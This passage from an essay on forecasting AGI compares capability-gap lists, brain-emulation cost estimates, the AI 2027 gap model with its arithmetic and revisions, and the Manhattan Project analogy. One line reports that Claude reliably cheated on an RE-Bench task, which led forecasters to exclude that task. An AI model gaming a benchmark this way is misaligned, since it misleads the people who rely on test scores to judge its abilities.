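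A simple extrapolation gives almost the same date. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% around September 2028. But Khoja doesn't base his forecast on this extrapolation, which supports it only weakly. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so there is no trend to extrapolate for that ability. The entire rise came from other abilities, two of which have already reached their maximum scores.

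The grades may be more useful for judging how much funding would help than for predicting when AGI will arrive. Khoja and Hiscott estimate that developers can gain about three-quarters of GPT-5's missing points through work they already know how to do. A larger budget should speed up much of that work, for instance by letting them hire more people to collect recordings of speech. The points for continual learning depend on a discovery, the kind of input McCarthy jokingly measured in Einsteins, and extra money may help less with that.

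### Lists drawn up by others

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed kinds of work that AI does badly, where Hendrycks and colleagues had listed mental abilities. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report for the institute on the state of AI in September 2025, asked what stood between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive labour. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, held a workshop and arrived at eight limitations. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a summary published that October, discusses them under six headings:

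- tasks whose results are hard to check
- tasks that take people a long time
- work in complex, messy environments
- reliability
- adaptability
- original insight

AISI also suggests what would count as progress on each. For tasks that are hard to check, progress might mean winning a competition with human judges, such as an essay prize. For long tasks, AISI uses time horizons, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR had found that time horizons in software engineering were doubling about every seven months. AISI extrapolated this trend to month-long tasks at a 50% success rate by 2030. For messy environments, it cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine but did not make a profit.

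These limitations make each other worse. If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of finishing a hundred steps without an error. An unreliable system will therefore also look bad at long tasks, and making it more reliable would improve its performance on them.

The choice of experts shaped AISI's list. Most of those it interviewed believed that continued scaling of large language models, the kind of AI behind GPT-5 and Claude, would be enough to reach AGI. AISI chose them because it wanted to study obstacles in the relatively near future, and it warns that they don't represent the full range of opinion. People who expect a paradigm shift might well have named other obstacles. Some of the interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, which is striking because believers in scaling had less reason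 than most to say so.

Heitmann and colleagues also ask which inputs would close the gaps. They found that much of the progress so far had come from more computing power, and they expected this to continue, but they were unsure how much of the remaining progress would instead require fundamental research. If more computing power would close a gap, one can at least estimate the cost.

Google DeepMind published the third list, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. In it, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name ten faculties that they think a highly capable and general system needs. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

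The paper's main contribution is a stricter way to test systems, in three stages. Testers give the AI a broad range of tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones, so that the developer can't have trained on them. They give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Then they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. This is clearer than "human level", which could mean beating half of the sample on all ten faculties or beating 99% of it. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier attempts to measure progress, including the AGI score, lack robust comparisons with people.

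So far, though, this is mainly a plan for testing. Burnell and colleagues profile only imaginary systems, because they don't think existing tests are good enough to profile real ones. Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. For half the list, then, it was hard to say how far current systems were behind people, let alone how long they would take to catch up.

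The lists overlap a good deal, but they often put the same weakness in different places.

| Weakness | Hendrycks and colleagues | AISI | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after training | Long-term memory storage | Adaptability | Learning, memory |
| Stating falsehoods confidently | Long-term memory retrieval | Reliability | Partly metacognition |
| Planning and staying on task | Part of reasoning | Long tasks | Executive functions |
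| Dealing with other people | Part of reasoning | Part of messy environments | Social cognition |
| Original ideas | Partly memory retrieval | Original insight | No separate faculty |
| Slowness | Speed | Not a heading | Measured separately |

All three lists include learning from experience. Since they come from a psychological theory, a set of interviews and a review of cognitive science, this is fairly good evidence that the gap was real and important. The lists differ most on originality. Most of AISI's experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out as a separate faculty because people can't agree on how to measure it, and they test only some of the abilities behind it, such as switching between ways of thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues give points for producing many ideas quickly, which is much easier than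 producing one good idea, so a system could in principle score 100% without discovering anything.

They also differ on whether it matters how a system does something. Khoja and Hiscott call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a long transcript to make up for its lack of lasting memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and mostly ignore how it works inside. They admit that this can go wrong, since a model that looks up a historical date online shows that it can search, not that it can remember. Still, a model that kept good enough notes might close the memory gap on DeepMind's list, while Khoja and Hiscott would still think a breakthrough was needed.

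Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given a shorter list. In a January 2025 interview, he said that AI systems still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and that they were surprisingly weak in some areas while very strong in others. He also wanted a system that could invent its own scientific hypotheses. His examples were inventing the game of Go, which AI already played at world-champion level, and arriving at relativity with only the information Einstein had. Both are demanding tests of originality, which his own researchers later decided not to list separately. He nevertheless thought AGI was probably three to five years away. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, cites him more recently on four items that all concern learning or memory: continual learning, larger context windows (how much text a model can take in at once), selective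 memory and more reliable long-term memory.

The number of items on a list means little, because people can divide the same abilities more or less finely. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use 18 capabilities and say that their set largely agrees with other recent ones. They also show how one might replace equal weights. They asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their own tasks, then compared the answers with the strengths and weaknesses of six AI systems. People in different fields gave fairly similar answers. The AI systems' performance varied more between capabilities than between model families. This suggests that different developers' systems mostly share the same weaknesses, in which case a list of gaps describes the state of the technology and not just one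 company's product.

These lists all cover difficulty, performance or time. None gives a cost for any item, so they can't yet replace the megaproject comparison for anyone who needs a budget.

### What it would take to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation, one proposed route to AGI, does have a detailed list of the equipment and computing power needed. It means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. A faithful copy should have all the original person's abilities, so researchers wouldn't need to work out what intelligence consists of.

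In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning requires machines that can preserve, slice and photograph a whole brain. Translation requires software that can trace every nerve fibre in the pictures, find the connections and estimate their strength. Simulation requires enough computer memory and processing power, a simulated body for the copied brain to control, and simulated surroundings.

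The processing power needed depends on how much detail the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling the brain as nerve cells that simply send each other signals would take about 10^18 operations a second. Modelling the electrical behaviour within each cell would take about 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry about 10^25. They extrapolated that a $1 million computer could first run these models in 2019, 2033 and 2044 respectively.

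The figure that Berg and Ho used for Nvidia's H100 chips, 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, gives rough prices for the same levels. The simplest model would need about $45 million worth of chips, the electrical one about $450 billion, and the chemical one about $450 trillion, which is several times the world's annual income. Even the price of the simplest model shows that the 2019 date was too optimistic, though computing power was the item with the best historical data. The range matters more, because one unanswered scientific question separates a model that would cost less than many office buildings from one that would cost more than Apollo.

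The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* revisited the same problem, reviewing progress in recording brain activity, mapping the brain's wiring and building models from the results. By then, scientists had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A large budget could buy many more microscopes for mapping, but a wiring diagram hasn't been enough to simulate even a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells. Scientists have had the worm's diagram since 1986 and still can't simulate everything it does.

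## Adding up the gaps in the AI 2027 forecast

The lists from Hendrycks and colleagues, AISI and Google DeepMind describe what AI lacks but don't estimate how long each item will take to achieve. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated how long it would take to close each of seven gaps and added up the times. They wrote the forecast to accompany AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates using the same method.

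Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI can do long enough tasks. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from a test they expected AI to master soon, then adds the months needed to get from there to the target. Lifland gave this model much more weight because he thought it useful to estimate the gaps explicitly.

### A target short of AGI

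The target is a "superhuman coder". A company has one when 5% of its computing power is enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents could do at least 900 times as much coding as the engineers.

The definition covers writing the code for an experiment, but not deciding which experiment to run. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to judge research ideas at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading company, but their definition doesn't require this. The coder also doesn't have to do any other job, so it could fall well short of AGI. The target is harder than AGI in one respect, because AGI only has to match people and could be slow and expensive. Lifland and Jurkovic chose it because they expected a superhuman coder to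 speed up AI research substantially, which might lead to more general systems soon afterwards. The seven gaps cover only the time until the first superhuman coder is developed.

### Starting from RE-Bench

The model starts when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks such as writing training scripts or making existing code run faster. A program scores each attempt. Skilled people had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored roughly 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one.

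Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They excluded one because models could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude reliably cheated on it. They set saturation at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts and is roughly what they thought the best person would average. The AI also had to cost no more than paying a person to do the work.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, with a ceiling of about 2, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year. The forecasters' own ranges were wider. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that saturation would come between September 2025 and January 2031, while Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026. Some caution was sensible, because scores often rise more slowly near the top of a test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*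 describes forecasters who expected an S-shaped curve on another coding test, SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

### Seven gaps in a row

An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be a poor engineer, because the benchmark's tasks are short, involve little code, and come with a program that scores the AI's progress. Lifland and Jurkovic arranged the further difficulties of real work into a series of milestones, each of which keeps the earlier requirements and adds a harder one.

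They could add the times because an AI can't reach a later milestone on this list before an earlier one. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with Lifland's 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long coding projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
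| Engineering complexity | Work with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
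| Other difficulties | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The time-horizon gap has the best supporting data. In addition to the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025, METR had found a doubling time of about three and a half months from 2024, though from few models. Lifland expected an AI that saturated RE-Bench to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.7 hours. The middle of his range for the milestone was about 89 working hours. Going from 2.7 to 89 hours takes about five doublings, or about 15 months at the three months per doubling he thought likely by then. His simulation, which allowed for faster and slower trends, gave a median of 18 months.

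There is also trend data for cost. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance on various tests fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. At the median rate, AI would become 30 times cheaper in about ten months.

Most of the other numbers are based on guesses, which the forecasters explain. For feedback loops, Lifland started with how much worse AI would do on RE-Bench if it could no longer try many times and keep the best score. He guessed that making up this loss would take 1 to 18 months, and that doing so would get AI only 5–50% of the way to handling work that is very hard to check. He also guessed that 10–50% of the problem would remain after the AI had closed the earlier gaps. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine these ranges, which produced an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months.

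One can check this. If making up the loss is 5–50% of the way, the whole distance is 2 to 20 times as long. The published explanation says 2 to 10, but only 20 reproduces Lifland's answer, so the 10 is probably a typing error. The median is then

√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 20) × √(0.1 × 0.5) = 6 months

The arithmetic is fine, but none of the three ranges comes from a measurement of how AI gets better at hard-to-check work.

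Jurkovic's estimate for the same gap is harder to follow. He reasoned that closing it would take 12 to 24 months and that the AI would already have covered about half of that. That leaves 6 to 12 months, yet his median is 3 months. He also thought training on easily checked tasks might generalise well, but he gave that as a reason to lower the bottom of his range.

### Why the medians don't add up

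Adding the medians gives a rough idea of the total, but it isn't the median of the total. Suppose a project has two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 20 months. The median for each is 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 21, 21, 23, 23 and 40 months. The median total is 21 months, because the project takes a long time if either gap does.

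Lifland's gaps have the same lopsided shape. He modelled most of them as lognormal, which means that a gap is as likely to take ten times longer than its median as ten times less. Taking ten times longer adds far more months than taking ten times less saves. His feedback gap has a median of 6 months, but its mean is

6 × exp(1.57² ÷ 2) ≈ 21 months

where 1.57 is the spread implied by an interval of 0.8 to 45. Unlike medians, means do add up. For the six gaps other than time horizon, Lifland's medians add up to 24.5 months and his means to about 68.

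The total also depends on whether the gaps tend to be long or short together. In the example, if both gaps always took the same time, the possible totals would be 2, 6 and 40 months. The median would fall back to 6, but the chance of waiting 40 months would rise from one in nine to one in three. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that an AI that struggled with one kind of difficulty would probably struggle with the others, so they sampled the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7. With that correlation, a rough calculation that treats all seven gaps as lognormal puts the median of Lifland's total at around 50 months rather than 42.5.

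### When AI helps to close its own gaps

These are months at the 2024 pace, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI research to get faster as AI did more of it. They assumed that half of the progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI help would speed up the algorithmic half. Lifland's median guess was that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast as in 2024 by the time a superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times.

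In between, the speed-up grows with the share of the total gap that AI has closed. For example, if algorithms are improving 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the multiplier when a share f of the gap is closed should be

1 + 0.1 × 75^f

Halfway between saturating RE-Bench and reaching the superhuman coder, algorithmic progress is 1.87 times as fast as in 2024. Growth in computing power doesn't speed up, so overall AI progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Over the whole period, the formula converts 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace into about 28 calendar months. If AI saturates RE-Bench in mid-2026, the superhuman coder then arrives in late 2028.

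The program that ran the forecast mistakenly used a different formula, which gave a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point and would cut the 28 months to about 22. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported the error, which was in one line of code, and estimated that it had changed the model's median by about nine months, more than Lifland's allowance for unknown difficulties.

The model also allowed for slower growth in computing power from 2029 and in the number of researchers from about 2028, and for companies having better AI internally than they had released.

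### Where FutureSearch disagreed

FutureSearch's medians add up to 32 months more than Lifland's. Almost all of the difference comes from feedback loops, engineering complexity and unknown difficulties. FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it roughly agreed with the others about when AI would saturate RE-Bench. It was also more optimistic about time horizons.

Its forecasters used the RE-Bench results to make a good argument about feedback loops. AI agents had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts had checked theirs about 3 times. Much of the agents' success came from repeatedly adjusting the starting settings, which works only if they can find out whether each change helped. That is harder at a company, where an engineer may have to satisfy dozens of people whose priorities conflict and change. Lifland shared some of this worry. He had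 often been surprised by how fast AI improved on easily scored tests, while its effect on real work was smaller than he expected.

Lifland estimated 3 months for engineering complexity, assuming that an AI able to do month-long projects would already have most of the skills for working with large codebases. FutureSearch replied that the AI might have to understand a million lines of code to make the right change, and that there were few data points to extrapolate from. If training required artificial examples of such work, producing them could be very hard. Both were guessing about an AI that didn't exist yet, but FutureSearch's estimate of 11 months seems to better reflect how little anyone knew.

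Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasons for their estimates of unknown difficulties, and FutureSearch repeated word for word the reasons it had given for feedback loops. FutureSearch's estimates for the two gaps, 18.3 and 14.7 months, may therefore partly count the same difficulty twice. If so, its total is too high, but Lifland's and Jurkovic's smaller estimates could still be wrong.

### The dates, and how easily they moved

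The simulations gave these dates for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (2026–2095) | – | – |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

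None of the three forecasters had an overall median of 2027. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving that year because 2027 was among the most likely single years in the models. The distributions are so lopsided that the most likely year comes well before the median. Lifland's range, from a few months away to after 2050, is closer to McCarthy's 5 to 500 years than you would expect from the title "AI 2027".

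In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, and its median became 15 months later. He credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added about eight months. New assumptions about the growth of the research workforce added four, and smaller changes partly offset one another. Lifland's view of what AI was missing hardly changed, and he kept the same ranges for the six gaps other than time horizon. The median moved because he changed how he converted months of 2024 progress into calendar time.

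### What the critics got right

Outside critics also checked the model and its code, and Lifland agreed to make further changes. One objection concerns the growth of time horizons. Lifland thought there was a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all future doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 months

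In the forecast, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether AI can do 15-minute or 15-second tasks at the start, so the measured starting point is almost irrelevant.

Lifland replied that anyone who starts from much shorter tasks should also consider this kind of acceleration less likely. In the May version, he made the probability of acceleration rise as time horizons grew. This is a reasonable fix, though the probabilities are still his own judgement. He also said that the acceleration mattered much less in the gaps model. His figures support this, since the change added about five months to the simpler model's median and took one month off the gaps model's median.

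The more damaging objection to the gaps model is that the simulation makes guesses look more precise than they are. It calculates what follows from a range of 0.8 to 45 months, but simulating 5,000 futures doesn't test whether that range is right. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. *Comments on AI 2027* also objects that people tend to find new gaps once AI closes the old ones.

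I would be wrong, though, to treat the alternative as free of guesswork.

### A new model without the list

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. Lifland later said he had distrusted the old model enough to set his overall forecast about a year later than its result. He considered the new one much better tested, and so less likely to contain simple bugs or conceptual mistakes.

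The new model forecasts an "automated coder", which is slightly easier to achieve than a superhuman coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model estimates how much "effective compute" this takes, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At first it based this estimate on METR's time horizons.

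This method doesn't list the gaps separately. Everything AI still lacks has to be reflected in one number, the time horizon that an automated coder would need. Lifland had already had to estimate such a number for the simpler model of April 2025. He thought a superhuman coder would have to complete six-month tasks in real work, but he raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, mainly because those tasks come with clearer feedback and METR's human testers weren't the best engineers. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. A single number also doesn't show which difficulties make the requirement so uncertain, as the list of gaps did.

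By August 2026 the group had come to see this as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift" (how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers), and preferred uplift.

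With uplift, nobody has to estimate each difficulty separately, because engineers' daily work already includes large codebases, vague instructions and missing tests. This is an advantage over both time horizons and the list. The calculation is also simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for the automated coder.

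But the starting figure is disputed. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, put the figure at 4. With the same doubling time and target, starting at 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and starting at 4 gives September 2027. The new method requires fewer guesses than the list, but its forecast still varies by more than two years depending on the starting figure.

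The forecasters still adjust for some gaps by hand. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Lifland moved his dates later to allow for shortages of training data and unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead suspected that AI's reasoning about what is true, and its tendency to do what people want, might improve more slowly than its technical skill.

### How the forecast has fared

There seems to be no public score showing whether any AI has saturated RE-Bench under the forecast's rules, but time horizons offer an indirect check. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that take a human engineer five hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the equivalent task length was about twelve hours. METR had found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the time horizon about five times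 shorter, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 2.4 hours. That is close to the 2.7 hours that Lifland expected at saturation. Opus 4.6 came out early in 2026, the year in which the S-shaped curve reached 1.5.

This is weak evidence. METR had so few long tasks that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lifland's figure also compares AI with top experts, while METR compares it with competent engineers. Still, nothing here suggests that the forecast's starting point was far too early.

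The AI Futures Project has graded the scenario more thoroughly than it has graded the gap model. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, the group put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Coding uplift lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

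The scenario was faster than the gap model's medians, so these grades can make the model look more optimistic than it was. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, well before Lifland's December 2028. The forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Yet in August, Lifland still thought his overall forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder was more accurate than the gap model's 2028.

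He changed his mind within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system could presumably do the engineers' work too, so the new forecast puts a superhuman coder about one or two years earlier than the gap model's first median. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to AGI, would arrive before 2028.

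The main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

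The evidence for such a large change is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data from the published report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, also thought the group had gone somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

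Other evidence from 2026 bears more directly on the list. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of the year AI will complete half of certain software tasks that would take people years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it predicts a time horizon of only hours or days. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI does far worse on the messy work inside companies. Naam found in OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied.

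If both are right, AI is improving quickly at long projects with automatic tests, which Lifland considered the largest gap, and more slowly at work without such tests. That would support FutureSearch's view that the feedback-loop gap would take the longest to close. It would also mean that a single time horizon hides the most important difference, a problem that was one reason for listing the gaps.

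## The view that the comparison holds only once the work can be listed

Some people accept the comparison with megaprojects only once researchers know what work remains. Their position is partly a reply to an objection in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), where Joseph Martin, a historian of physics, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, argued that the atomic bomb came out of an unusual set of circumstances that AI did not share.

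### Five differences from the Manhattan Project

Physicists had done most of the hard science before the Manhattan Project began in 1942. Martin and Halina count about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics before it. According to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by about that summer, and the biggest remaining obstacle was separating uranium isotopes. AI researchers did not know the principles behind intelligence in 2019 and still don't, though this difference may matter less than Martin and Halina thought. Engineers built useful steam engines for a century before anyone had a theory of heat that explained them, and developers have made AI far more capable since 2019 without a theory of intelligence.

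Building the bomb was also a tightly constrained problem. Physicists knew that enough of the right material would explode if they packed it closely together, so the work was to make the material and pack it. They also had an unmistakable test of success, which AGI still lacks.

The concentration of experts was also unusual. Scientists who fled central Europe in the 1930s joined a talented young generation of American physicists, and the war let the government put almost all the relevant people to work on one goal. The blog post *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) compares the result to a chain reaction, in which talent became dense enough for ideas to multiply. AI experts are also fairly concentrated. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises a report by an international panel for Stanford's long-running study of AI, which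 found that a few American and Chinese organisations dominate work on the most advanced systems. But these organisations compete and keep secrets from one another, so ideas spread less freely than they did at Los Alamos. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) also reports that the number of AI researchers moving to America has fallen 89% since 2017.

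Martin and Halina's point about money is out of date. They thought that only a wealthy state, and probably only one at war, could spend the equivalent of $30 billion on a single technical project. Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its cost reached just $12 billion. But according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round in early 2026, nearly four times what the Manhattan Project would cost today.

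Finally, the people building the bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Germany turned out to be nowhere near, so the urgency came from a belief about a rival, and beliefs about China could have the same effect. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump has stressed the importance of beating China in AI, which suggests some of the same urgency. But the government has much less control over AI than it had over the bomb project, which Roosevelt did not run on a voluntary basis. Trump lets developers choose whether to show new models to intelligence agencies before release.

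The most lasting differences, unsettled science and a loosely defined goal, also matter most for estimating effort. More money and fear can speed up work that people know how to do, but they don't identify what work is needed.

Martin and Halina suggested comparing AI with the electrical grid instead. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, while people argued about what form it should take and who should control it. The companies connected it gradually to existing systems. Governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale, and its effects were enormous but spread out.

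The comparison with the grid fits the AI industry of 2026 rather well, because companies sell each generation of AI while they build the next. It is much less useful for estimating a total, because the grid had no defined end point and so has no final cost or completion date to scale up. Someone who defines AGI as a score on a test does have an end point, and can still reasonably ask how much it would take to reach it.

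### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas cited Martin and Halina's article a year later and largely agreed with it about the state of AI research. But they thought the differences from the Manhattan Project might be temporary. Nuclear physics in 1932 didn't resemble the Manhattan Project either, but by 1942 it was ready for such a project. They asked how anyone could tell when AI had made the same transition.

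They borrowed the term "surface area" to describe how readily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. The larger the surface area, the more easily a government or company can buy progress.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a goal needs s years of work that people must do in sequence and d years of work that they can divide up perfectly, both at today's budget. With m times the budget, it takes

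s + d ÷ m years

If one year of a ten-year job is sequential, ten times the budget cuts the job to 1.9 years. If nine years are sequential, the same increase cuts it only to 9.1 years, and a hundred times the original budget would save one more month. Real work never divides perfectly, so the 1.9-year figure is optimistic.

Levin and Maas made the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose the US government had started looking for military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, the year James Chadwick discovered the neutron, and had spent 40% of GDP on it instead of 0.4%. They think the government probably still would not have had a working bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet divided the problem into parts such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

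They are probably right about 1935, though the money might have achieved something. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some atoms without realising it. Chemists in Berlin identified fission only at the end of 1938. If a rich government had paid twenty laboratories to repeat Fermi's experiments, one of them might well have noticed it years earlier. Money can therefore help reveal what work needs doing as well as get known work done, but it does so unpredictably, because no one in 1932 could have known that fission was the discovery to fund.

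In Levin and Maas's terms, the runway begins when researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and defined the remaining problems well enough for a massively funded project to reach AGI within a few years. Forecasters can reasonably scale up the Manhattan Project's budget and schedule only after that point. This position combines the two methods, since forecasters have to examine the list of missing pieces before deciding whether past megaprojects are a useful guide.

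They described three possibilities for AI in 2020:

- **The runway lies ahead.** More basic research has to happen before a crash programme can succeed. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely.
- **AI is already on the runway.** Researchers have made the necessary breakthroughs, perhaps without knowing it, and only need to add computing power, data and larger models. Levin and Maas left open whether this would produce AGI with GPT-5 or GPT-12.
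- **There is no runway.** Some cheap final idea, perhaps from mathematics or neuroscience, suddenly turns existing technology into AGI. Nobody ever has a roadmap, and a huge budget never becomes particularly useful.

GPT-5 fell well short of AGI, but that rules out only the fastest version of the view that by 2020 AI was already on course for AGI.

Levin and Maas considered it unlikely that there would be no runway, because all of the most comparable projects, including Apollo, the Human Genome Project and CERN's Large Hadron Collider, had been completed through large-scale engineering. But they chose these examples from a list of megaprojects, and every completed megaproject involved large-scale engineering. A fairer sample would include goals reached through one inexpensive idea, but those tend not to appear in histories of big science. The precedents therefore don't establish Levin and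 Maas's conclusion, though it may still be right, since current AI depends on enormous amounts of hardware.

### The six signals in late 2026

Levin and Maas proposed six kinds of evidence that the surface area of AGI is growing. They admitted that the criteria were vague, explaining that anyone who could make them fully concrete would already know how close the runway was.

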